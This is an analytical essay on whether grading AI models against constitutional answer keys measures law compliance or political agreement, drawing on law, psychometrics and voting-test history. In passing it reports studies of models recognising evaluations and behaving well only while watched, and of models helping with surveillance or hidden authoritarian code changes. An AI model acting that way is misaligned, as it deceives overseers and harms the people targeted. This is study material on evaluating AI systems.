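# Whether grading AI models on constitutional questions tests compliance or political conformity

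## What a constitutional test of an AI model is

In a constitutional test of an AI model, an examiner asks the model questions about a nation's constitution and scores its replies against a list of answers that count as correct. In the United States, the Supreme Court gives the final judicial ruling on what the Constitution means.

In AI, "constitution" can also mean a document a company publishes to set out the values it wants its models to have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution, and *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) discusses documents of this kind. Researchers also test models against them. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports that the violation rate on Anthropic's document fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for the later Sonnet 4.6. A company can explain what its own rules mean, but an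 examiner who works from a national constitution has no such author to consult, and constitutional experts disagree about its meaning.

### Why anyone wants such a test

Much of the case for testing comes from the proposal in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Governments may soon give such agents a good deal of official work. O'Keefe and colleagues fear "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever gives the orders and will break the law when that helps.

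*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) takes an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 decision on presidential immunity. A president orders Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Human soldiers have a legal duty to refuse and can be imprisoned if they obey, but an AI agent can't be imprisoned. In a less dramatic but perhaps more plausible example, AI agents at the tax authority pick the president's opponents for audit and leave no record of having chosen them. Lawsuits after the fact are a weak remedy because immunity doctrines protect officials and the state from many of them, so the paper argues for having the safeguard in place before the agent starts work.

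O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing each AI agent before it is deployed in a government role where a lawless agent could threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. Only agents that reach "some minimal score" could be deployed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could enforce this by funding government AI agents only if the agency proves, with a specified evaluation method, that they follow the law. The proposal does not cover every law, since jaywalking matters less than murder or the Constitution, and O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure how far to apply it to private companies.

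Why law, and not morality? A later report, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, names four advantages:

- Legitimacy: elected legislatures make law, whereas a small and unrepresentative group of developers picks the moral values in a model.
- Authoritative sources: lawyers broadly agree on where to look (constitutions, statutes, court decisions), and ethics has no comparable list.
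- Precision: legal prohibitions, though often badly drafted, tend to be clearer than moral ones about what they require.
- Procedures for resolving disputes: when people disagree about a law, a court can decide.

Legitimacy is partly a political question. The Fordham article describes the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, whose image generator depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and cites studies that place chatbots' stated politics on the center left. Law was supposed to offer a way out of the dispute over political bias, which also motivates federal rules on neutral AI. A constitutional test that rewarded one political camp would therefore fail by the proposal's own standard.

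The four advantages are most convincing where the law is clear. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that lawyers disagree considerably about what the law is and how to reason about it, and claim only that legal arguments are easier to assess than ethical ones. A court's decision ends a dispute by binding the parties, even if it doesn't persuade the lawyers who thought the other side was right. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle an unclear point of law. It could use its own judgment, at the risk of acting on wildly unorthodox conclusions, or predict what a court would decide.

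Hernandez Delgado (2025) is more skeptical in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, arguing that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will find ways around its purpose, while following its spirit requires the moral and social judgment that the appeal to law was meant to avoid. Hernandez Delgado also questions what a passing score proves, since capable models can sometimes recognize an evaluation and behave well until it ends.

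### How a test works

The examiner writes a question and the model returns a response. An answer key lists what counts as correct. A human marker or, more often now, another AI model compares the response with the key and awards points, which add up to a score. The pass mark is the score required for a given outcome, such as permission to deploy the model.

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put 2,303 questions to 20 models, including 203 on the Chinese Constitution. Of those 203, 90 covered facts, 90 covered the understanding of its provisions and 23 presented scenarios. Three AI judges marked each response. To check the judges, the researchers had three legal experts mark a sample of 249 and treated the experts' majority vote as correct.

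The AI judges matched the experts' majority vote 98.8% of the time, but the experts agreed with one another much less. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.610, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The judges' agreement with the majority, measured by the closely related Cohen's kappa, was 0.927. Because the answer key was the majority vote, it left out the experts' disagreements.

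Chinese models complied more often than foreign ones in every category, but the gap was widest on constitutional compliance and "core socialist values" and narrower on commercial matters. Cui and colleagues connect this to ideological alignment. A Chinese regulator may want a test to measure such alignment, but in a country whose parties dispute what the constitution means, that would be a reason to examine the answer key closely. O'Keefe and colleagues' list of things to check in any benchmark includes how subjective the correct outputs are and whether they will stay correct over time.

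### Knowledge, verdicts and actions

A test may measure what a model knows about the law. The answer to "How old must a president be?" is in the Constitution (at least 35), and the answer to "What did the Supreme Court decide in this case?" is in the published reports. A test may instead measure the model's verdict, which is its answer to a constitutional question, such as "constitutional" or "unconstitutional", apart from its reasons. Or it may measure conduct, in which case the examiner gives an agent an order and some tools and records what it does. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing evaluations measure how well models perform legal tasks, not whether the models themselves comply with the law.

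A model can recognize a harm and still help commit it. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, gave five openly downloadable models each scenario twice, once with a request to identify the harm and once with a request to help commit it. In 79% of the model-scenario pairs involving surveillance, the model recognized the harm in the first version and gave substantive help in the second. Closed commercial models helped with far fewer surveillance requests, 9.4% on average, so the gap is not a fixed property of the technology. Bugaud studied harm rather than constitutionality, and much harmful conduct is constitutional. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise reports that agents tend to put the task ahead of the legal limits on it.

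Grading what an agent does requires a different kind of answer key. In *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which covers European Union law, the grade depends on the values an agent enters when it calls a software tool. These are mostly fixed strings and yes-or-no settings, so a program can check them without reading an essay. Because of this design, the benchmark leaves out tasks with several dependent steps.

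The best-known political example is probably Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval*. It has 138 scenarios in which someone asks a model for help with an authoritarian project, at six levels of difficulty from blunt requests to well-hidden ones. AI judges scored each response out of 5, and 4 or more counted as resistance. Hall tested five models in March 2026, and newer versions have since replaced the leading ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

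Then, at the hardest level, Hall hid the purpose in a code base and asked for a routine change. All five models complied with almost every request. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the database was for. This is the only level that resembles an agent's work, since the others are mainly conversation. The answer key also reflects Hall's own view of what counts as authoritarian, which is a separate question from what the Constitution forbids. Hall acknowledges that the same request could describe repression or ordinary public administration, depending on context the model cannot see.

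### The legal terms

*District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) illustrates most of the legal terms used here. In that case, the Supreme Court considered a ban on handguns in the capital. Its holding, the legal ruling that decides a case, was that the Second Amendment protects a person's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense. Five of the nine justices formed the majority. The other four dissented, meaning they voted the other way and published their reasons. A dissent has no legal force, though a later Court may adopt its view.

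A holding becomes a precedent, a ruling that courts follow in later cases. Lower courts must follow the Supreme Court's precedents, so they must apply *Heller* to cases about handguns in the home, even though lawyers still argue about whether the five justices read the amendment correctly. The Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, as it did in 2022 when it ended the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognized in 1973.

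Some of that argument is about how to interpret the Constitution. Originalism is the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when adopted. The standard example is Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion in *Heller*, which relies on what the words "keep and bear arms" meant to readers in 1791. Living constitutionalism is the view that the Constitution's application may develop with society. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the majority held that the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments", also from 1791, rules out the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Over Scalia's dissent, the majority relied on "evolving standards of decency" and counted the states that had given up the practice.

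Originalists are mostly conservative and living constitutionalists mostly liberal, but there are exceptions. Justice John Paul Stevens, a liberal, also argued from founding-era history in his *Heller* dissent. Anyone who builds a law-abiding AI system faces a practical choice of interpretive method, which Kolt and colleagues list among the design decisions, with originalism as one option. The writer of an answer key must also choose a method or leave the choice to whichever court or panel supplies the answers.

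### The sample test

An invented test with 100 questions and a pass mark of 90 makes it possible to compare answer keys on the same material. Eighty are settled questions, on which competent lawyers of all political leanings give the same answer, such as the minimum age of a president. The other 20 are live disputes, on which competent lawyers disagree after considering the same materials. One is whether the Second Amendment protects a private right to keep a handgun at home.

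Three invented models sit the test.

| Model | 80 settled questions | 20 live disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-siding | All correct | Gives the verdict of the Supreme Court's majority |
| Dissent-siding | All correct | Gives the verdict of the dissenters |
| Both-sides | All correct | States both positions and does not choose |

In this example, each question is worth one point, with no partial credit or deductions unless a marking method has its own rule. The 80–20 split is a round number, not an estimate of how much constitutional law is in dispute. The questions are assumed to be sorted correctly already, though in practice people would argue about the sorting. Each model is also assumed to answer the same way every time, though real models often don't.

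In all 20 disputes, the Court's majority takes the conservative side and the dissenters take the liberal one. The real Court is less uniform, but the simplification makes the effect of an answer key easy to see. A liberal majority would reverse the direction of that effect.

Whether a question is settled also depends on its wording. "What did the Supreme Court hold in *Heller*?" has a settled answer, even for a lawyer who thinks the decision was wrong. The 20 disputed questions are about what the Constitution itself requires, so a model has to take a position to answer them. All three models earned 80 points on the settled questions, and each needs at least ten more from the disputed ones to pass.

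## The argument that the key rewards one side, premise by premise

Only the 20 disputed questions can separate the three sample models. The complaint that such a test measures politics has four premises:

1. Some of the questions are live disputes.
2. Opinion on those disputes divides along political lines.
3. The answer key counts one side's verdict as correct.
4. Officials use the score to approve models, or developers use it to train them.

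Therefore, a pass partly reflects agreement with the side the key favors. An examiner with no political aims could produce this result.

### What the disputed questions do to the score

Let *c* be the share of questions that are still in dispute. Suppose two models answer every settled question correctly and differ only in their politics. If the key's answers favor the same political side in every dispute, the model on that side scores 1 and the other scores 1 − *c*. This gap of *c* is the largest that politics alone can produce. If the pass mark is *p*, the lower-scoring model fails whenever 1 − *c* is less than *p*.

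In the sample test, *c* is 0.20 and *p* is 0.90. If the key always takes the majority's side, the majority-siding model scores 100. The dissent-siding model scores 80 and fails, as does the both-sides model, because it gives no verdict on the disputes. If the examiner reverses the key on the disputes, the dissent-siding model scores 100 and the majority-siding model fails, although neither has changed its answers.

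Real models also make mistakes about settled law, and the model that sides with the majority can make more of them without failing. It could get ten settled questions wrong, including one on the minimum age of a president, and still pass with 90. The table shows how this advantage changes with the number of disputed questions, for a 100-question test with a pass mark of 90.

| Live disputes | Best score open to the disfavored model | Settled questions it can miss and still pass | Settled questions the favored model can miss and still pass |
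|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | It cannot pass | 10 |

If the test has ten disputes or fewer, the disfavored model can pass, but it still has less room for error. The "partly" in the conclusion can also be quantified, since a model that passes the sample test must answer at least 70 questions on settled law correctly and agree with the key in at least ten disputes.

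### Right answers that nobody can demonstrate

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that almost every hard legal question has a right answer. If so, perhaps the examiner only has to work out the answer to a disputed question and put it in the key.

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and reasonable lawyers disagree about whether that makes it sacrilegious. Many people conclude that the question has no right answer. Dworkin thinks they are relying on what he calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a legal claim can't be true if nobody can demonstrate that it is true once all the physical and behavioral facts are known. Demonstrating a claim here means giving arguments for it that nobody who understands the language could rationally reject.

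Dworkin's reply uses a game about *David Copperfield*. The players debate claims about David that Dickens never wrote, and a claim counts as true if it explains what is in the novel better than its opposite does. Competent players sometimes disagree, but they still have reasons for preferring one answer, and it would be odd to tell them that no answer is ever better than another.

Dworkin thinks law works similarly. A legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it over its opposite. The best justification has to fit the settled law and be good political morality, meaning that it comes close to the rights people really have. Dworkin expects ties between the two sides in a developed legal system to be "so rare as to be exotic".

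H.L.A. Hart, whose theory was the main rival to Dworkin's, left more room for choice in applying rules. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture. Better drafting can reduce but not remove it, because the people who write rules can't foresee every case. They also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee, such as how much quiet they would give up so that children can play. Whoever applies the rule in such a case has to choose, and the choice can be reasonable without being the only correct one.

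The legal philosopher Lon Fuller questioned even Hart's plain cases. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller asked about a working military truck set up in the park as a memorial. A truck is obviously a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without considering the rule's purpose. An examiner therefore shouldn't sort questions into settled and disputed by how clear the wording looks. Here, whether a question counts as settled depends on whether lawyers agree.

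It makes little difference to a test whether Hart or Dworkin is right. On Hart's account, the answer key to a disputed question records somebody's choice, while on Dworkin's it may record the truth, but the examiner can't show that it does. Dworkin compares the uncertainty to the question of whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, which has a true answer that historians can't establish. Even if Richard did it, a history exam that marked "yes" as correct would still reward candidates for sharing the examiner's opinion.

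Dworkin's theory may strengthen the complaint. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, writes that Dworkin understood legal arguments as evaluative arguments of political morality. An examiner who followed Dworkin would therefore have to take a position on political morality before writing the key, and Dworkin accepts that lawyers with different moral theories will weigh political morality differently. A wise examiner might be right more often than not, but to check this we would need a list of right answers that both sides accepted, and we don't have one for live disputes.

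### Disputes that do not follow party lines

The premise about political division is weaker, because lawyers disagree about many questions on which neither party has a position. *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) gives an example about the Third Amendment, which restricts the government's power to house soldiers in private homes. Two models gave opposite answers about who counts as a "soldier", and it is hard to classify either answer as liberal or conservative. One answer used the word's literal meaning. The other, from Claude 3, an Anthropic model released in 2024, included any agent of the government, on the grounds that the amendment was meant to keep the government out of people's homes.

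Even famous cases can divide the justices across ideological lines. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects burning the American flag in protest. Scalia, a conservative, joined the majority, and Stevens, usually counted as a liberal, dissented. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Court considered whether prosecutors could use a laboratory report without calling the analyst to testify. Scalia and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed with the conservative John Roberts and the liberal Stephen Breyer.

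Still, Coan and Surden, following the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, observe that the justices disagree about the most contested social and political questions along much the same lines as everyone else. This observation is not based on a count of cases, and it covers only the most contentious questions. Coan and Surden add that constitutional disputes in the lower courts, and those that never reach a court, often have clearer answers. So a test built from landmark Supreme Court cases will probably contain many partisan disputes, while one built from the everyday work of a government agency may contain few.

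The premise is safer if it covers only the disputes that divide people politically. Two models that differ only in politics will answer the other disputes the same way, so those disputes don't affect the gap between their scores. Suppose eight of the 20 disputes in the sample test cut across party lines. The political gap then falls from 20 points to 12. But even if both models match the key on all eight, the dissent-siding model scores only 88 and fails. It can pass only if ten or fewer of the disputes are partisan. The eight nonpartisan disputes are still a poor measure of whether a model obeys the law, but for reasons that aren't political.

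### Recording the law without endorsing it

Someone can also write current law into a key without approving of it. Giving a student a point for correctly reporting the holding in *Heller* does not make a marker a conservative.

Hart compares a supreme court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's rulings are final, so disputing one doesn't change the score. But the scorer can be wrong, because the scorer is supposed to apply the game's scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

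The objection works for settled questions about what the Supreme Court has held or what a lower court must now do, but not for the 20 disputed questions in the sample test. If the key gives the Court's holding as the only correct answer to those, the examiner is treating the Court's rulings as infallible because they are final. A model that sides with the dissents then loses 20 points, even if the examiner has no opinion about any of the disputes.

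Hart notes that where a rule is unclear, the most a lawyer can usefully offer is often "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do". An examiner could rewrite some disputed questions to ask for that prediction and use later decisions as the key. A model could then earn the point even if its own answer to the legal question differed from the court's.

Rewriting the question this way separates compliance from conformity. A model complies when it acts within the law as the courts apply it, including rulings it would have decided differently. It conforms when it gives the favored side's verdict as its own. Suppose a city official tells an AI agent to organize the seizure of handguns that residents lawfully keep at home. The model that sides with the dissent could refuse because *Heller* protects those residents, and add that it finds the dissent more persuasive. It would be compliant even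 though it fails the sample test. The model that sides with the majority could pass the test and then carry out the order, much as the models in Bugaud's study recognized harmful surveillance and helped with it anyway.

### Scores meant only for information

A slanted key would do little harm if nobody acted on the score. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, officials would act on it, but an examiner might instead publish scores only to inform readers.

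The scores would probably not stay purely informational. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) note in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that benchmark scores already influence procurement guidelines and developers' pre-deployment checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that benchmarks help determine which changes to a model count as improvements.

Companies also advertise their results. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *There is no free benchmark*, describe a press release in which the legal software company Paxton AI announced an accuracy of more than 94%. The task was so easy that simple programs that only check which words appear in a text score almost perfectly on it. Guha and colleagues also warn that developers may train on published questions, either deliberately or because the questions end up in the text they collect from the web.

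The dissent-siding model already answers all 80 settled questions correctly, so its developer could raise its score from 80 to 90 only by training it to change its verdict in at least ten disputes. That training would not make the model any more law-abiding. To raise its score, the developer of the both-sides model would have to teach it to take sides.

The premise can fail, though, if an examiner keeps the questions private, sets no pass mark and reports the disputed questions separately. Readers would learn how each model answers them, and developers would have much less reason to change those answers. But then the test wouldn't keep lawless agents out of government, which is what O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it for.

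### What the score is evidence of

Psychologists call what a test is supposed to measure its construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about that construct. Validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. The sample test might measure agreement with the key very well but measure obedience to the Constitution poorly.

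Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it claims to measure. The most common scoring method, exact matching, at least partly determined the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Exact matching suits arithmetic well, but when a constitutional question has two defensible answers and the key lists only one, it marks the other wrong.

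Guha and colleagues point out that many legal tasks have no agreed standard of quality. There is no universally accepted measure of a good contract, for example, so two careful examiners could rank the same systems differently.

Bean and colleagues advise examiners to measure only the phenomenon they care about. Psychologists use the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences between scores that are caused by something else. If the sample test is meant to measure compliance, all of the difference between the scores of the majority-siding and dissent-siding models is construct-irrelevant.

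Something similar happens in polls that test political knowledge. *A Measurement Gap?* (2025) found that on American commercial surveys, people who don't know an answer often guess the one that suits their party. This makes the two parties look further apart in knowledge than they are. The partisan gap was roughly 40% smaller on scales without the question features that inflate scores.

### Finding the questions that favor one group

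Human testing has a standard method for finding individual questions that favor one group over another. A question shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, when people from two groups who are equally able have different chances of getting it right. ("Item" is the testing profession's word for a question.)

LSE (2015), a London School of Economics blog post, gives the example of a survey question about a fact often taught in American high school civics classes. The question is harder for a Latino respondent who went to school abroad than for a White respondent with the same amount of education, so Latinos look less informed than they are.

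The word "equally" matters in the definition because a researcher has to compare people of the same ability. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) separates DIF from "impact", which is a plain difference between two groups' results. A group that has studied more should do better, and that alone doesn't make a question unfair.

The usual way to do this is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discuss as a tool for studying biased questions. On a constitutional test for AI models, it could work as follows:

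1. The researcher forms two groups of models with different politics, for example by training copies of the same models to argue as conservatives or as liberals. A separate political questionnaire could also do the sorting. The researcher can't sort the models by their answers to the disputed questions, because that would guarantee the result.
2. The researcher matches the models on legal knowledge by putting those with similar scores on the 80 settled questions into the same band.
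3. Within each band, the researcher takes one disputed question and counts how many models in each group match the key.
4. The researcher combines the bands into a single odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that, among equally knowledgeable models, politics makes no difference to the chance of getting the point.

Here are some invented results for the question about keeping a handgun at home, with 20 models from each group in each band.

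| Score on the 80 settled questions | Conservative models: match the key / don't | Liberal models: match the key / don't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76–80 | 18 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 36 |
| 70–75 | 15 / 5 | 5 / 15 | 9 |

The combined ratio is the sum of *wz*/*n* over the bands divided by the sum of *xy*/*n*, where *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* are the four counts in each row, from left to right, and *n* is the number of models in the band. That gives (288/40 + 225/40) ÷ (8/40 + 25/40), or about 15.5. Among models with similar legal knowledge, the odds of matching the key are over 15 times as high for a conservative model as for a liberal one.

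Matching the models on their total scores would treat models with different knowledge of settled law as equals. In the sample test, the dissent-siding model's total is 80. A majority-siding model with the same total would have earned 20 points on the disputes and only 60 on settled law. A researcher who matched the two would find that liberal models did suspiciously well on the settled questions, and might flag a question about the minimum age of a president as politically biased. Researchers usually guard against this by removing suspect questions from the matching score. Briggs includes this step, called purification, in one of the methods taught in *Differential Item Functioning*. Matching on settled questions excludes the disputed ones from the start.

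Stewart and colleagues show that DIF results for AI models can depend heavily on how the models are matched. They compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. When they matched the models on overall tendency to refuse, 13 of the 398 questions showed DIF. When they matched them separately within each type of request (direct, set in a longer context, or for copyrighted text), only one did. The narrower matching may have removed false positives, but they acknowledge that it may also have absorbed real differences between the companies. They also warn that models from one company share training methods, so 21 of them provide less evidence than 21 unrelated people would.

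The method is fairly new to AI. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, called its systematic use across model families "still nascent". Since then, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) has applied it to translated benchmarks. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, showed DIF compared with English, as did 31.8% of those in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

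A flagged question isn't necessarily a bad one. Briggs calls DIF necessary but not sufficient for bias, and the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organization, combines the statistics with human judgment, according to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003). Suppose one group of models consistently answers that a state may ignore federal court orders it dislikes. The question would show a large DIF, but the key would be right, since competent lawyers of all leanings agree that a state may not. The statistics can find the questions on which politics matters, but lawyers have to decide whether the law on them is reasonably disputed.

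If a question turns out to be unfair, the examiner can drop it. *An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use* examined political knowledge questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The scales researchers had been using didn't allow valid comparisons between groups, but a subset of the same questions did. If the examiner dropped all 20 disputes from the sample test, all three models would get a perfect score on the remaining 80 questions.

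Comparing the two political groups' totals can miss biased questions, because the biases can cancel out. Let *s* be the share of disputes in which the key marks the conservative answer correct. If each model always gives its own side's answer, the gap between their scores is *c* × |2*s* − 1|. In the sample test, the gap is 20 points when *s* is 1 and zero when *s* is one half. In the second case, both models score 90 and pass, although each of the 20 disputed questions favors one side. If the key marks the conservative answer correct in 11 disputes instead of ten, the scores become 91 and 89, and the liberal model fails.

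A large gap in total scores also doesn't prove that any question is biased. In Stewart and colleagues' data, models that companies keep closed averaged 0.776 on HarmBench, and models with openly available weights averaged 0.507, yet no question showed DIF between them after matching. The totals may reflect a real difference in how often the models refuse. A constitutional test should likewise give a lower score to models that break the law more often, whatever their politics. The both-sides model scores 80 however the key divides the disputes, so balancing the key to equalize the two sides doesn't change its score.

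## Official tests of constitutional belief, for people and for AI

When a government sets a test and decides which answers are correct, it can deny a person the vote, a career or citizenship for a wrong answer. American governments have given people such tests for more than a century, and courts have had to decide which ones the Constitution allows.

### Louisiana's interpretation test

From 1921, Louisiana's constitution required people registering to vote to "give a reasonable interpretation" of any clause in the state or federal constitution. For decades registrars mostly ignored the rule, because the Democratic Party's whites-only primary already shut Black voters out of the only election that mattered. The Supreme Court ruled against white primaries in 1944, and by March 1956 the Black share of registered voters had risen from 0.2% to about 15%. The legislature then created what became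 known as the Segregation Committee, which required registrars to attend its meetings. Registrars in at least 21 parishes (Louisiana's counties) began to use the interpretation test.

The registrar chose the passage and decided whether the answer was right, with no written standard for either. The state constitution had 443 sections, including one on the taxation of rolling stock. In *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that Black applicants got technical passages like that one. White applicants more often got passages they could answer with a stock phrase such as "freedom of religion," and many of them saw cards with sample answers.

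One white applicant passed with the answer "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". The registrar rejected a Black applicant who gave a fair summary of the Fourth Amendment, explaining that nobody can take a person's belongings from their house without a warrant specifying what to search for and seize. Another rejected applicant said the registrar had agreed with the answer, but "it wasn't like she wanted me to say it".

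In the 21 parishes, the number of registered Black voters fell from 25,361 to 10,351 by August 1962, while white registration hardly changed. The test was only one cause of the drop. Segregationist groups called Citizens' Councils also challenged Black voters' existing registrations, so those voters had to register again under the test.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck the test down in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), in an opinion by Justice Hugo Black that called it "a trap."

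The racial discrimination would have been enough to condemn the test, but the judges also objected to its design. The trial court wrote that a test without standards leaves room even for "unthinking, purposeless discrimination". It quoted *Davis v. Schnell*, a 1949 case about a similar test in Alabama, in which the judges pointed out that Supreme Court justices often disagree about what the Constitution means. If the justices can't agree on a passage, the registrar decides which interpretation counts as correct.

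A written key fixes part of this problem, since every candidate is marked against the same answers and outsiders can check the marking. Louisiana made a similar change in 1962 with a new "citizenship" test. Applicants drew one of ten cards, each with six multiple-choice questions, and had to get four right. The Supreme Court barred the 21 parishes from using the test until all their voters had registered again, because otherwise white voters who had already registered easily would never have had to take it. The Court did not decide whether the test itself was constitutional.

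A written answer key stops a registrar from inventing the answer to a settled question. When the question is still disputed, whoever writes the key decides which answer counts as correct. That person may be fairer than a Louisiana registrar, and certainly more consistent, but still has to pick a side.

### Promising to uphold the Constitution

States also decide who may practice law, and during the Cold War some bar committees asked applicants about communism. Sara Baird, who had passed Arizona's written bar exam, gave the state's bar committee a list of the organizations she had belonged to since she was 16, including a church choir, the Girl Scouts, the Young Republicans and the Young Democrats. She refused to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or any group that advocated overthrowing the government by force, and the committee stopped processing her application.

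In *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Baird by five votes to four. Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said a state may not ask about people's views solely to withhold a right or benefit because of them. Potter Stewart agreed with the result on narrower grounds, because Arizona's question covered people who had joined a group without knowing its aims and the state bar had said it would reject an applicant for believing in violent overthrow of the government. Byron White, dissenting, thought a state could ask questions to find out whether a lawyer would advise clients to break the law.

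The Court was more lenient in another case that year. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond* describes a New York rule that applicants must prove they believe in the country's form of government and are loyal to it. The Court upheld the rule after accepting the state's assurance that "belief" meant only willingness to take the constitutional oath in good faith. New York's questions about associations were also narrower than Arizona's, covering only groups whose violent aims the applicant had known and shared.

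Massachusetts required public employees to swear to "uphold and defend" the federal and state constitutions and to oppose the overthrow of either government by illegal means. Boston State Hospital dismissed a sociologist, Mrs. Richardson, who refused to take the oath because she believed it was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the oath by four votes to three in *Cole v. Richardson* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a government may not make a job depend on an oath about political beliefs, but he found this oath acceptable because it only committed employees to "live by the constitutional processes of our system".

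Lower courts made the same distinction. Pelegrin recounts that a federal panel upheld a Colorado oath in 1967, reasoning that supporting the Constitution "does not call for blind subservience". The court in *Socialist Workers Party v. Martin* (1972) objected to an oath that required candidates to "believe in and approve of" the present form of government. It reasoned that a candidate could uphold the Constitution while campaigning lawfully to change that form.

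A government may ask people to promise to act within the Constitution, but it runs into legal trouble when it asks them to hold a particular view. A person can keep the promise without holding the view. Dissenting justices, for example, have sworn to support the Constitution, and they publish opinions arguing that the majority has misread it.

An oath is a poor test, though. Justice John Marshall Harlan II called the Massachusetts oath "no more than an amenity", and a developer could train almost any model to recite it. These cases also protect people, who have consciences and rights, and don't prevent a government from asking a model whether *Heller* was correctly decided.

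White's argument therefore has more force for AI than it did for Baird. An examiner has a good reason to ask about a model's views if they predict lawless conduct, but would need evidence that they do. Bugaud's models recognized harmful surveillance and then helped with it, which is a reason to doubt that stated views predict conduct. Nobody would expect a model's opinion of the *Heller* dissent to predict whether it obeys a court order.

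### The citizenship test

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) publishes an official list of civics questions and answers for citizenship applicants to study, and an officer later asks each applicant some of the questions aloud. Most of the answers are beyond dispute, such as the number of senators per state, but the answer about whom a senator represents has changed twice.

| Version | Who takes it | Accepted answer | To pass |
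|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | People who applied before December 1, 2020, or from March 1, 2021 to October 19, 2025 | All people of the state | 6 of 10 |
| 2020 | People who applied between those two periods, who could choose the 2008 version instead | Citizens of their state | 12 of 20 |
| 2025 | People who apply on or after October 20, 2025 | Citizens of their state, or people of their state | 12 of 20 |

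CLINIC (2020), a Catholic network of immigration lawyers, predicted that the 2020 answer would cause controversy and noted a similar new answer about members of the House. The American Immigration Council's *Trump's Citizenship Test Scrapped by USCIS Over Politicization and Complexity Concerns* calls the 2008 answer the correct one. The Constitution doesn't explicitly settle the matter. The Seventeenth Amendment provides that the people of each state elect its senators, but it doesn't specify whom the senators represent.

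USCIS withdrew the 2020 test in February 2021, a month after Joe Biden became president, saying it might create barriers to citizenship. The second Trump administration brought most of it back, but USCIS's *2025 Civics Test 128 Questions and Answers* (2025) accepts either answer, so the answer key hasn't simply followed the party in power. The 2025 version is still current in 2026, and The Spokesman-Review's *We the People* lists both answers.

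One disputed answer rarely decides whether someone becomes a citizen. If officers choose questions at random, each has at most about a 16% chance of being asked (20 out of 128), and an applicant can miss eight of the 20 and still pass. With a pass mark of 60%, questions still in dispute could fail someone on their own only if they made up more than 40% of the test. On the sample test, they would have to make up more than 10%.

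The procedure for changing the answer key is a bigger worry. In a November 2025 letter published by Senator Hirono's office (2025), the signatories complained that USCIS had changed the test without a formal public comment process. An agency could presumably revise an answer key for AI models the same way, and a developer might then have to retrain its model to match.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

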